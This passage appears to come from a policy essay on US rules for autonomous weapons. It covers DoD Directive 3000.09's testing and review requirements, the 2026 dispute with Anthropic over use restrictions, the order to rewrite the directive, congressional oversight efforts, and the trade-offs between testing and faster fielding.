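American policy already includes several of these safeguards. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires "realistic" testing against enemies who adapt and use countermeasures. Testers must also look for unanticipated behaviour that emerges when a system's parts interact. The results must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected, but the directive doesn't specify a failure rate or number of trials. The department's research chief is to oversee the setting of minimum standards for risk and reliability.

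After the initial operational tests, any further change needs testing to make sure it has not damaged critical safety features. Testers must identify new operating states, such as searching, attacking or returning, and may have to test the whole weapon again if the rules for switching between states change. Full retesting would be sensible after an accident like the one in Channel Islands Harbor, where a drone boat switched to autonomous mode while still under tow.

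A weapon must complete its attacks within a time, an area and other constraints "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it can't, it must end the engagement or obtain new input from an operator. Software can enforce this rule when the limit is a deadline or a boundary on a map. Such a check would not have stopped the munition that dived at the tank on the bridge, because the attack was within its permitted area and time.

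Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The research chief joins them before development, and the acquisition chief joins them before fielding. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to non-targets, that a legal review is complete, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment can require a new review.

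The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review. It also exempts supervised weapons that defend against targets such as missiles and aircraft, if they are protecting bases, crewed vehicles or ships, or deployed drones. The Patriot's automatic mode probably falls within this second exemption, although its record in 2003 is some of the clearest evidence that supervised weapons can kill friendly crews. Exempt weapons still need testing. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, even though self-copying attack code has no ammunition limit.

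In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review. The waiver clause does not mention the separate rules on testing and design, so those should still apply. But without the review, the most senior officials would not have to confirm that anyone had followed them.

Human Rights Watch (2023) credited the department with taking oversight seriously but called the directive an inadequate response to the dangers. One weakness is that an administration can change the directive without a vote in Congress, because it is departmental policy.

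### The dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum calling for an "'AI-first' warfighting force", NOTUS reports. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that his department adopted a policy the same month requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

Anthropic refused to drop contract terms barring its models from use in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using the company's technology. The Congressional Research Service reports that Hegseth then directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it.

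Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) took the decision as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to maintain meaningful safeguards. That may be too strong, since the directive's testing rules stayed in force. One can also reasonably argue that elected officials, not a company, should decide which lawful missions the armed forces carry out. But the company that trained a model may know more than its customer about where the model fails. Its refusal to supply the model for a certain use can work as a design limit, though a government can remove that limit by switching suppliers.

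The presidential memorandum of 5 June tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This should prevent a supplier's unannounced update from putting a new flaw into every weapon that uses the system at once. But it could also keep a supplier from withdrawing a model it had just found to be dangerous, unless officials agreed quickly.

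### The order to rewrite the directive

The same memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered yearly reviews of it. The White House wanted agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also required AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and called for standard testing methods within 120 days. These aims can conflict, and the memorandum does not specify which parts of the directive should change.

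The Pentagon does not appear to have published an updated directive by early December, three months after the deadline, though it may have finished one without releasing it. The 2023 version is the latest public text, so claims about what the new rules allow are guesses.

The directive does not require a human in the loop, though officials sometimes assume it does. One official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". An Army colonel made much the same mistake in 2021, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. A rewrite of the directive could still narrow the senior review, make waivers easier to get, or weaken the rules on realistic testing and on ending an engagement.

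Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth on 12 June with six questions about such changes. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, what would protect civilians in countries that host American forces, whether the department had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and who was responsible for reducing civilian harm. Two questions concerned enemies who might deliberately provoke an accident. An enemy might trick a hastily fielded drone into killing civilians in an allied country, in the hope that the country would close its bases or airspace to American forces. An average failure rate from a test range would be a poor guide to that risk.

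Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. When NOTUS interviewed him the week after he sent the letter, he had not heard back. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who handled the previous update, was less worried. He trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons, but thought Congress should write into law the human role in decisions about force.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, finished on 10 June, would write the existing review process into law. It would also require fail-safes, records of the data and logic behind each target selection, and a central repository of failures and near misses, the Arms Control Association reports. The draft largely endorses autonomous weapons, but it would require systems to allow human supervision and intervention, which could be difficult for a munition without a radio link. Congress had not enacted the bill by early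 December.

### The case for faster fielding

Delaying a weapon for more testing can also lead to deaths. If a gun that shoots down drones would save 40 soldiers a year, a six-month delay would lead to about 20 deaths, so on that measure the testing is worthwhile only if it prevents at least that many. It may well not be worthwhile for a short-range gun that fires at drones over a front-line base, but the same delay would be much easier to justify for a drone that hunts people in a town.

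In a memorandum dated 5 November, Hegseth ordered officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. This is a fair way to show the risks of caution. The Senate's incident repository would show the risks of haste, and officials need both records to judge whether they are moving too fast.

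Competition also puts pressure on testing. CSIS writes that nobody has fielded complete autonomy on board a drone, and that Russia has come closest by repeatedly improving the V2U without the ethical and regulatory limits that Western countries have. If an enemy changes its tactics every few weeks, a two-year test programme may measure a weapon against tactics the enemy no longer uses. Engineers could then learn more from careful use in small numbers than from another year on a test range.

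This is a good argument for staged fielding, but staged fielding depends on people who can inspect each stage and stop the next one. The Senate draft gives much of that work to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two-thirds. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the new command, a headquarters meant to combine the military's scattered drone programmes, is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. Officials issued the plan on 30 November, about 300 days before that deadline. To show by then that even one new weapon fails less than once in 10,000 trials, testers would need to run about 100 trials a day without a failure.
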